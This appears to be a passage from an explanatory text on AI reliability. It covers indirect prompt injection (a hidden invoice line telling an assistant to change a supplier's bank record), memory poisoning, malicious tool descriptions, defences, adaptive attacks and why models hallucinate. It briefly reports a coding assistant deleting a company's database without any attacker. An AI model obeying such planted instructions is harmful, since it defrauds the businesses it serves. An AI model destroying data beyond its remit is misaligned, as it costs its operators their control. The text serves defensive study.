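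The argument is persuasive for a model that only employees use, but it depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even accuracy in Raff and colleagues' example falls from 94.05% to about 86%, which many robust models would reach. Even if the robust model withstood only three attacks in four, it could lose up to 7.6 percentage points of accuracy and still be worthwhile. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. They recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models many other businesses use. They expect the need to grow as ordinary security improves and attackers run out of easier methods.

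### Anonymous, repeated attempts

The strongest objection concerns systems that anyone can use anonymously, as often as they like. If each attempt has a 33% chance of success, an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or about 98%. Even at 1% per attempt, 459 attempts give a 99% chance. The share of attacks p also rises once an attacker has found something that works, so it is not fixed for a given business.

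Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system. They suggest that a system should stop responding after several suspicious inputs. This works well if the operator can recognise a returning attacker. If each new account allows three attempts, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker needs about 34 accounts for each success. Getting that many accounts is hard if each requires a verified company, but easy if each requires only an e-mail address.

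Some attackers can avoid such limits altogether. In one of the eight cases, researchers fooled the malware detector in Cylance, an antivirus program, by adding text from harmless software to malicious files. Anyone could install the program at home and test files against it without the company noticing. Raff and colleagues concede that robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies in this case.

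Robust models do not fully answer the objection either. A score of 75% under attack means the test attacks still succeeded on a quarter of the pictures, and an attacker can often choose which picture to use. An attacker who tries ten at random has about a 94% chance of finding at least one that is vulnerable. An operator who has to accept anonymous inputs should therefore expect some attacks to succeed, even with a robust model, and limit the damage a wrong output can do.

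## Instructions hidden in the input

An attacker can make a model answer a question about an image wrongly by altering the image. With a language model, an attacker may be able to replace the question itself by planting instructions in the input, which is called prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in content the model retrieves, such as an e-mail or a web page, so the attacker never has to use the system directly.

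### One sequence of tokens

When the invoice assistant handles e-mails, its software joins the company's standing instructions, the clerk's request (such as "process this morning's invoices") and the contents of the e-mails, in that order, into a single text. The software converts this text into a sequence of tokens. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate which token should come next, adds that token and repeats. If the model's output has a certain format, the software carries it out as a command.

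Markers separate the parts of a model's input. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of message: system messages from the developer, user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs, which include search results and retrieved files. But the markers are also tokens, and nothing in the software stops text marked as tool output from influencing the model's next command. Training has taught the model to follow instructions in text, and only further training makes it weigh one part differently from another. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that a language model does not distinguish between data and instructions internally and only predicts the next token.

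Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with an extra line, in white letters on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that its record needs updating before the comparison. A clerk won't see the line, but the software extracts it with the rest of the text, and the model may issue the command that updates the record. If it does, the comparison finds a match. The fraudster had no access to the supplier records but used the assistant's. Security engineers call a program that misuses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them a confused deputy.

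Some instructions in an invoice are legitimate. Invoices ask for payment within 30 days or for a reference number on the transfer, and an assistant that ignored such requests would be of little use. Whether it should act on an instruction depends on what the company has authorised, which it can't determine from the wording alone. A fraudster could also leave out the injected instruction and print his own account number on a convincing invoice. That would be a false statement rather than a prompt injection, so a model that never obeyed strangers could still queue the payment.

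### Jailbreaks and SQL injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants output that the developers prohibited, so the model can defeat the attack by refusing. In an indirect injection, the user is honest. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent must then ignore the planted text while still using the genuine data around it. If the invoice assistant stopped work whenever an e-mail looked suspicious, anyone could halt the company's payments by sending a suspicious e-mail.

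SQL injection, a much older attack on databases, is less similar to hiding instructions in a model's input than it looks. A careless website builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a search box. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the database may run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the command with a gap for the visitor's text, which it sends separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills the gap, so no text can change that structure.

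David C warns that the comparison with SQL injection misleads experienced web developers into expecting an equivalent fix. A database engine processes commands and data differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference, but a language model processes both the same way. The history of SQL injection is also discouraging. People described it in the 1990s, but by his account attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

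### Poisoned memory and tool descriptions

An ordinary injection works only while its text is in the model's input. But many agents keep notes between sessions, and their software adds those notes to later inputs. In memory poisoning, an injection makes the agent save a note that affects later sessions. For example, if planted text in an e-mail makes the invoice assistant save a note that a supplier has a new account, the note can affect every later invoice from that supplier, even after someone deletes the e-mail. The attacker can send many e-mails and needs only one to plant the note.

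Memory poisoning does not change the model's parameters, so an operator can undo it by deleting the poisoned note, which is much easier than undoing data poisoning. Finding the note is harder than deleting it, because the assistant wrote it and it may look like any other. An operator who records which e-mail led to each note can find and delete every note that came from a malicious e-mail.

Tool descriptions can also contain instructions. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other programs, each program supplies a description of what it does, and the agent's software puts that description into the model's input. If a dishonest supplier adds instructions to the description, the model receives them in every session where the tool is connected, even if it doesn't use the tool.

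Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes the first malicious MCP program that researchers found in circulation. The package, postmark-mcp, went through fifteen clean versions before its author added a line of code that sent data to an outsider. This was conventional malicious code, which works without misleading the model. But a supplier could change a tool's description just as quietly, so approving the tool once is not enough. An operator can store a hash of the approved description and block the tool if the description changes.

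### How often it occurs

The best count so far of prompt injections on the public web comes from an academic study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, the public web archive, for 3,963 typical phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. They reviewed the matches because many were tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as injections, on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million pages. These pages belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts. The search would have missed injections worded differently.

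Site operators had placed about 81% of these instructions on their own sites, while comments and other user posts accounted for 1.8%. Most were not attempts at theft. The most common template in the wider collection, which also drew on two other search services, was an instruction to return random numbers. Thousands of others were meant to protect content from copying or to expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 were meant to improve someone's reputation. Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise affected pages. The models followed the instructions in at most 8% of trials when given only plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when also given the page's structure.

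Google ran a similar search on several editions of the archive and had its Gemini model and then human reviewers check the results. In April 2026 it reported that malicious cases, meaning attempts to steal data or destroy files, had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, and if they were small, such as a rise from 25 cases to 33, the increase could easily be chance. The monthly archives also vary between two and three billion pages, so a larger archive could explain part of the increase unless Google corrected for size. Google found little sophistication and thought that most of those responsible were individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

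Forcepoint, which sells protection against such attacks, described the same kind of material in more alarming terms. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for the company, analyses ten live pages. One contained instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another contained instructions to delete files. But the list also includes a page with instructions to write a poem about corn, which Sewani classes as denial of service, and one with instructions to insert the word "cows" into summaries. Ten chosen examples can't show how common attacks are, though Sewani calls hidden instructions to send users to another site one of the most widespread patterns. In the data of Khodayari and colleagues, one of the ten most common templates did this, and all 1,262 instances of it were on a single host.

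Sewani also takes the repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools, but people copying a joke would produce the same repetition. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

In June 2026 OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security, reported on the security of agents. According to Help Net Security, the report links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in OWASP's list of risks to agents. This count of categories does not support the article's headline, which links most failures to prompt injection. Two of the most striking incidents in the article had other causes. In one, an attacker stole the credentials for publishing a popular software package. In the other, a coding assistant deleted a company's database without any attacker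 being involved.

None of these searches covers private e-mail, where someone trying to defraud the invoice assistant would send an injection. The searches show that many people are willing to try injections on the public web, but they provide little evidence of how many serious attackers are sending them to companies.

### Marking, ranking and filtering

The simplest defence is to mark untrusted text clearly, for instance with special delimiters, and tell the model to treat the marked text as data. Another is to repeat the user's request after the retrieved text, so that the last instruction the model receives is the user's. A third is to add a detection classifier, a separate model that screens incoming text and discards anything that looks like an injection.

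He and colleagues compared these methods on AgentDojo, a public test in which agents do simulated office, travel and banking tasks. They combined users' tasks with attackers' tasks in 420 ways and tried each of five pre-written attacks once on every combination. They also gave the agents 97 tasks without an attack. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without attack |
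|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Marking (Spotlighting) | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the request | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| Classifier (PromptGuard) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| Classifier (PIGuard) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |

Marking helped little on average. It made almost no difference against an attack that imitated the model's own message markers, which succeeded 45.7% of the time with marking and 46.2% without it. The classifiers stopped far more attacks, but they discarded all of each flagged text, including facts the agent needed. Under the imitation attack, PromptGuard let through 0.2% of injections, but the agent finished the user's task in only 16.2% of cases.

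Attacks are also much rarer than honest messages, so even a fairly accurate classifier can flag mostly honest ones. If the company receives 10,000 e-mails a month, two of them malicious, and a classifier catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, someone has to examine about 102 messages to find two attacks. David C particularly advises against blocking messages based on a list of known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

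Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build the distinction into the model. They compared existing language models to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. They proposed an instruction hierarchy in which system messages outrank user messages, and both outrank text from tools. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits the higher ones and ignore one that conflicts with them. If it can't continue without following the conflicting instruction, it should refuse.

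To teach this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, they generated two kinds of training examples:

1. For instructions that fit, they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into parts and placed the parts at different levels. They trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
2. For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranking instruction. Another model, rewarded for confusing the first, wrote the injections for search results.

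The trained model's resistance to revealing its system prompt improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks also improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. However, the training also made the model sometimes refuse harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming the model should ignore every instruction on a web page.

Later research has tried more levels of priority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five and includes the severity of a violation in the training objective. But a trained hierarchy can still fail badly. The five pre-written attacks of He and colleagues succeeded 47.3% of the time against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which has a hierarchy built in. He and colleagues had no version of the model without the hierarchy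 for comparison, so the hierarchy may still have prevented some attacks.

### Attackers who keep trying

A pre-written attack is a weak test of a defence, because a real attacker can change an attack that fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They adapted their attacks to each defence and used considerable computing power and human effort to improve them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported attack success rates were close to zero for most of them.

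He and colleagues' results for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, show how such a gap arises. Two of their five pre-written attacks never succeeded in 840 attempts on the undefended model. They then used a program that rewrote its attack after each failure, for up to 248 tries per task, and it hijacked the same model on 28 of 40 tasks. Those 40 tasks were a hard selection for the model to defend, since simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, as Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains. Even so, a zero success rate for fixed attacks is clearly weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who can experiment.

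An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of tries, and a rate for one number of tries can't be safely converted into a rate for another. After special training, 0.48% of single pre-written attempts succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B. If tries were independent and all tasks equally vulnerable, 248 tries would succeed on about 70% of tasks, but the rewriting program succeeded on only 5%. Vulnerability probably varied widely from case to case, as with the backdoors of Hu and colleagues.

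A fraudster may not see why an attempt on the invoice assistant failed, but he may be able to practise on his own copy of the product, as the researchers who fooled Cylance's malware detector did.

### Training on attacks

Developers also use attacks to improve a model. Google, for example, has specialist teams simulate attacks on Gemini in its office software and uses their findings to strengthen its defences. Automated tools can produce many more attacks than people can, and adversarial training then teaches the agent to resist them. In tests by He and colleagues, however, tools that found more working attacks mostly produced weaker agents.

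The researchers ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer against both models, Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then trained each model on each tool's attacks, either by fine-tuning it on correct actions or by reinforcement learning. They tested the models with three new attacks on the 40 AgentDojo tasks. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks.

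| Model and training | RL-Hammer: attacks in the set | RL-Hammer: tasks hijacked of 40 | PISmith: attacks in the set | PISmith: tasks hijacked of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 11 | 7,132 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 4,282 | 6 | 7,132 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 10 | 1,783 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 1,671 | 6 | 1,783 | 8 |

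The larger set gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but the difference is big only in the first row. In the other rows it is one or two tasks, and the two Llama sets are almost the same size. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that more attacks always help, but much weaker reason to think that they generally do harm.

He and colleagues suspect that the tools kept reusing a few tricks. A tool earns a reward for each success, so it can keep repeating a trick that works. RL-Hammer has an option that rewards variety, but it measures variety by comparing wording, and the developers had reported that the tool could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist it but remain vulnerable to others.

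Their alternative, PIPETTE, measures variety by strategy. A language model describes how each successful attack diverted the agent, and a program reduces these descriptions to a list of recurring strategies. Each new attack gets a score E between 0 and 1 for how fully the known strategies explain it. The tool earns an extra reward of s·(1 − E), where s is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A successful attack with a familiar strategy therefore earns almost nothing extra, even if its wording is new. PIPETTE's set was the largest, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B, and it produced the strongest defence in all four set-ups. This fits the view that variety matters more than size, although He and colleagues do not claim that variety is the only cause.

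PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains. Before each action, the agent has to check whether the latest text contains an instruction, and whether the planned action serves the user's request. A single reward at the end of a task cannot separate an agent that obeyed the attacker from one that stopped too early. PIPETTE therefore adds a reward for each token, based on

log(p₊/p₋),

where p₊ is the token's probability when a note tells the model to ignore the planted text, and p₋ its probability when the note tells the model to obey it. If the first digit of a fraudster's account number has a probability of 0.02 under the first note and 0.8 under the second, the value is −3.7, so training discourages that digit. The notes exist only in training, where the developer knows which text is the attack.

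The rewriting program hijacked 28 of 40 tasks on the original Qwen3.6-27B, 12 after an earlier form of training called SecOPD, and two after PIPETTE. On GPT-OSS-20B the number fell from 37 to four, and on Llama-3.1-8B from seven to one. A second program with up to 250 tries did no better, hijacking zero to two tasks on each of the three trained models.

On tasks without an attack, the agents did about as well after PIPETTE training as before. Of 97 such tasks, Qwen3-4B completed 63, up from 60, and the other three models each changed by one task. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning on the RL-Hammer set had reduced the number Llama-3.1-8B completed from 39 to 15. Under attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task slightly less often after PIPETTE training, in 35 or 36 of 40 cases, down from 39.

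These are strong results for open models, but the test was limited. Both attack programs relied on a model with only four billion parameters, and neither received any information about PIPETTE. They adapted to what they observed, whereas Nasr and colleagues designed their attacks around each defence. PIPETTE could do considerably worse against attacks designed specifically for it. The sample was also small, so even where no attack succeeded on any of the 40 tasks, the true success rate for similar tasks could be as high as about 7%.

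### Whether the model can be fixed

People who say that prompt injection cannot be fixed may mean that no defence is guaranteed to work today, or that no such guarantee is possible. The evidence that none exists today is very strong. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tried, and the best-trained agents that He and colleagues tested still failed on some tasks. Even a failure rate of zero in tests would not guarantee that a defence always works.

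David C comes close to the second claim when he calls language models "inherently confusable" and sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. The best reason for his view is that retrieved text has to influence the model to be useful. In current designs, any token can affect any later one, and no component limits that effect to supplying facts. Training can only make bad effects less likely, and training examples cover a tiny fraction of what an attacker could write.

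The best reply to this argument is that it describes only how developers build models now. Ordinary computers also store programs and data in the same form, as numbers in memory, but engineers added mechanisms to keep them apart. David C himself mentions one, a feature of some processors that tags memory by purpose. Developers could similarly label each token with its source, using software outside the model so that no e-mail could forge the label. Wallace and colleagues also regard the lack of privilege levels as a gap that developers can fill. A model trained on limited examples will not necessarily fail on others, since a system can learn a general rule from a few cases.

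A label that no one can forge would defeat the attack that imitated message markers, but proving that the model always respects the label is harder. Randomized smoothing provides a proof for image classifiers, but only for changes below a certain size. A sender can write anything in an e-mail, so a comparable proof would have to cover every possible message while still allowing honest messages to affect the result. David C gives reasons to expect that this will remain out of reach, but does not show that it is impossible.

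For a company choosing a system now, the first claim is enough. David C recommends reducing both the likelihood and the impact of attacks, mainly through restrictions outside the model, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. Better training still makes a practical difference. The invoice assistant's limit is one wrong payment in about 1,330, or 7.5 in a month with 10,000 invoices. If it were as vulnerable as the original Qwen3.6-27B was on the 40 hard tasks, 11 persistent fraudsters a month would push it over that limit. With PIPETTE's rate of 5%, it would take about 150.

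## Why models produce false outputs

The invoice assistant can invent a purchase order number even when nobody is attacking it and every invoice in the inbox is correct. This is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Hallucinations have several causes, and a remedy for one may not address another.

### What counts as a hallucination

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a common distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions the model received. For example, an invented order number is a factuality error, while a summary that gives €140 as the amount of a €410 invoice contains a faithfulness error.

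A model may repeat an error from its source, such as a wrong tax number on a supplier's invoice or a popular misconception in the training data. It may also state an outdated fact, which was true when developers collected the training data but no longer is. In a reasoning slip, the model has the information it needs but processes it wrongly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. A deliberate falsehood is one that someone asked for, such as a fictional story or a denial of a known fault that an operator told the model to give.

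Many researchers use a narrower term, confabulation, for an answer the model gives without enough knowledge to support it. Such answers tend to change from one attempt to the next. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew the date. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A misconception copied from the training data is more likely to be the same each time. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning, relies on this difference.

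If a lawyer asks for precedents and the model cites a case that no court ever decided, the citation is a hallucination by any of these definitions because it is false, unsupported and presented as fact. But if the fake case was already in the lawyer's draft and the model repeated it in a summary, the model copied an error.

A correct guess is harder to classify than a wrong one. If a model with no information about someone's birthday names a date, it will be right about once in 365 attempts. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which excludes the correct guess, but a definition based on whether the model had information to support its answer would include it. Tests that compare answers with a key give full marks to any correct guess, and about half of blind guesses on yes-or-no questions are correct.

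### Why generating is harder than classifying

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pre-training leads to some false outputs even if the training text contains no errors. Their proof compares generating valid statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The classifier accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

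generation error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of training text that does. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a share a of the errors. There are a·|E| of these, each with a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a share a of the model's output.
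2. Suppose it wrongly rejects a share b of the valid items. Then a share b of the training text lies below the threshold, and so does at least b − δ of the model's output. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is errors.
3. The errors in step 1 lie above the threshold and those in step 2 below it, so the two shares add up to at least a + b − |V|/|E| − δ. Since half the test items are of each kind, a + b is twice the misclassification rate.

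Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can classify it well, and the bound permits a low rate of spelling errors. But no pattern connects people to their birthdays, so if the training text does not give someone's birthday, the classifier can do no better than a coin toss, and the bound on the rate of wrong dates is close to 100%.

The bound is informative only if δ is small. Pre-training tends to make δ small because its objective rewards assigning high probability to the training text. If the model assigned too much or too little total probability to outputs above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its score on this objective. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The theorem therefore applies mainly to base models, which have had only pre-training. Post-training can increase δ, and a model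 that avoids errors on facts it cannot learn must have a large δ.

### Facts that appear only once

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data can be used to estimate how many are missing from it. If one statement is removed at random from a collection of statements about birthdays, the rest lack that birthday only if it appeared exactly once. The share of statements that appear once is therefore an estimate of the chance that the next statement will contain a birthday that is new to the model. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

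If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorised those birthdays, and the errors come mostly from birthdays that do not appear at all. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because each one appears many times in the training text.

The exact theorem subtracts 2/364 to account for the number of wrong dates, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for chance variation in N training examples. With δ at zero and 20% of facts appearing once, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for one million. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary and independent. A model can often infer someone's native language from their country, so it should make fewer errors on such facts than the theorem implies.

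### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training reduces these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models counteracts this by rewarding guesses. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

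To discourage guessing, a benchmark can deduct L points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). For a threshold of t, the penalty must be t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3. A model that is 70% likely to be right would lose 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% likely would gain 0.2. The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. For the invoice assistant, where a correct payment saves €3 and a wrong one loses €4,000, the penalty would be about 1,333 points and the threshold 99.925%.

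*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the work, tested how the grading rule affects how useful a remedy appears. The researchers gave SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of 2025. The remedy was to have each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors for every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved the score at every penalty for errors that the researchers tried, though with no penalty they adapted it to choose the better of the two answers.

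Telling the models about the penalty was not enough to make them cautious. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment shows that measuring accuracy can make a useful remedy look bad, but not how much this has influenced developers. Training experiments give more direct evidence that rewards matter. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of one point for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty, and zero for a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA and 27.5% of those in GPQA, two standard question sets. A model could earn full marks under this rule by always declining to answer, so the training also penalised large departures from the original model's behaviour. *Rewarding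 Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. They adapt an argument that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to compare infinite sets. They number the models in a list 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and number all possible questions the same way. They then define the correct answer to question i as something other than model i's answer, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to question i instead differs from the answers of all models from 0 to i, each model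 is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, which a computer could calculate, and that the model learns only from example questions and answers. Its strongest assumption is that the truth can be any computable function, including one built to contradict the models. The proof therefore does not show that a model must make mistakes about medicine or law. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem for all computable models does not apply to models that use outside knowledge, such as a database.

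Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample, they describe a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article for a general audience, also says that hallucination is not inevitable, because language models can abstain when uncertain.

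The formal definition that Xu and colleagues use counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct answer is something else, but in their discussion they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They argue that once a model answers any question outside its training data, someone can define a world in which that answer is false. The database system avoids this because it answers questions using only its stored answers and its calculator.

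The counterexample also assumes that the stored answers are correct and that the system recognises exactly which questions it can answer. Recognising those questions is easy for a database but hard for a general-purpose model, as the negative scores on SimpleQA show. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. So a system that never hallucinates is possible, but nobody has shown that one can be as broadly useful as today's language models.

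For most purposes, how often a model produces false outputs matters more than whether the rate can reach exactly zero. A model that fails on every millionth question would fail infinitely often over an endless series of questions, but few users would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this position. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) pointed out that any model that gives every possible text some probability will occasionally produce a false one, and set out to estimate how often. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the general form of that estimate is uninformative once the training data are too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

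### Rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering without searching the web. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. When the benchmark began in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest, at 28% (Artificial Analysis, 2025), but the questions have since changed.

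A model can know little and still have a low rate, since a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. On the older question set in September 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% of answers correct and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures below are approximations calculated from these.

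| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

The first model is better if wrong answers carry no penalty, and the second is much better if they lose three points each. Fable gave more correct answers than any other model, but its figures imply a hallucination rate of about 69%. The last column is calculated as if the models would give the same answers under a heavier penalty, but a model told about the penalty might abstain more.

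Rates also vary greatly from one test to another. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, 57 models classified 200 invented species of microbe and could answer "NA" if they did not know a name. Their hallucination rates ranged from 0.5%, for GPT-5-nano, to 92%. On HalluHard, a benchmark of conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, GPT-5-nano's rate without web search was 85.1%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Recognising that a name is unfamiliar, when "NA" is an option, is evidently much easier than writing a detailed answer in which every claim has to be supported.

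Web search reduced hallucination rates on HalluHard, but they remained high. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and 30% with it. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### What retrieval fixes and what it adds

In retrieval, software searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the results to the model's input. The model can then take a fact from that text instead of relying on what it retained from training. This helps most with rare and recent facts, which training data are most likely to lack. If the invoice assistant looks up an order number in the company's database, it is much less likely to invent one.

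HalluHard measured how often models answering research questions cited sources that do not exist, and how often they made claims that the cited source does not support. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of invented sources fell by 82%, from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of unsupported claims fell by 65%, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Unsupported claims were then over four times as common as invented sources. They are also harder to catch, because a reader who checks only that the source exists will miss them.

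Retrieval also introduces errors that a model working from memory would not make. The search may return an old price list, or the record of a different company with a similar name, and the model may repeat the wrong information. Several of the chatbots that NewsGuard tested cited Pravda pages they had found by searching. Retrieved text can also contain a prompt injection. The invoice assistant can even repeat its own error if its records contain an account number that it misread earlier.

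Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful. Suppose the search finds the right document for 90% of questions and the model reports it correctly 95% of the time. The model then answers 85.5% of all questions correctly and 4.5% wrongly from the documents. If it guesses on the remaining 10% and is nearly always wrong, its total error rate is close to 14.5%, but if it declines to answer them, the rate stays at 4.5%. Retrieval may also do little to prevent reasoning errors. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in a word already has the word in its input.

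## Estimating when an output is likely to be wrong

Because wrong payments are costly, the invoice assistant should queue a payment only if the details are more than 99.925% likely to be right. To apply this rule, it needs an estimate of how likely each output is to be wrong. It can then abstain on doubtful cases and leave them to a clerk, but if the estimates are bad, it will queue wrong payments and give clerks correct ones to check.

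### Noise and lack of knowledge

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If a digit on an invoice is so smudged that it could be a 3 or an 8, even the best model cannot tell which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of information, as when a supplier uses a layout that was missing from the training data. More training examples reduce epistemic uncertainty, but they don't help with the smudged digit, which requires a better scan.

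A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. Suppose a hospital trains several models on different samples of its archive, and their average probability of disease for a scan is 50%. If every model gives 50%, about half of similar scans probably show the disease. If half the models give 1% and the other half give 99%, the archive contains too little information about such scans.

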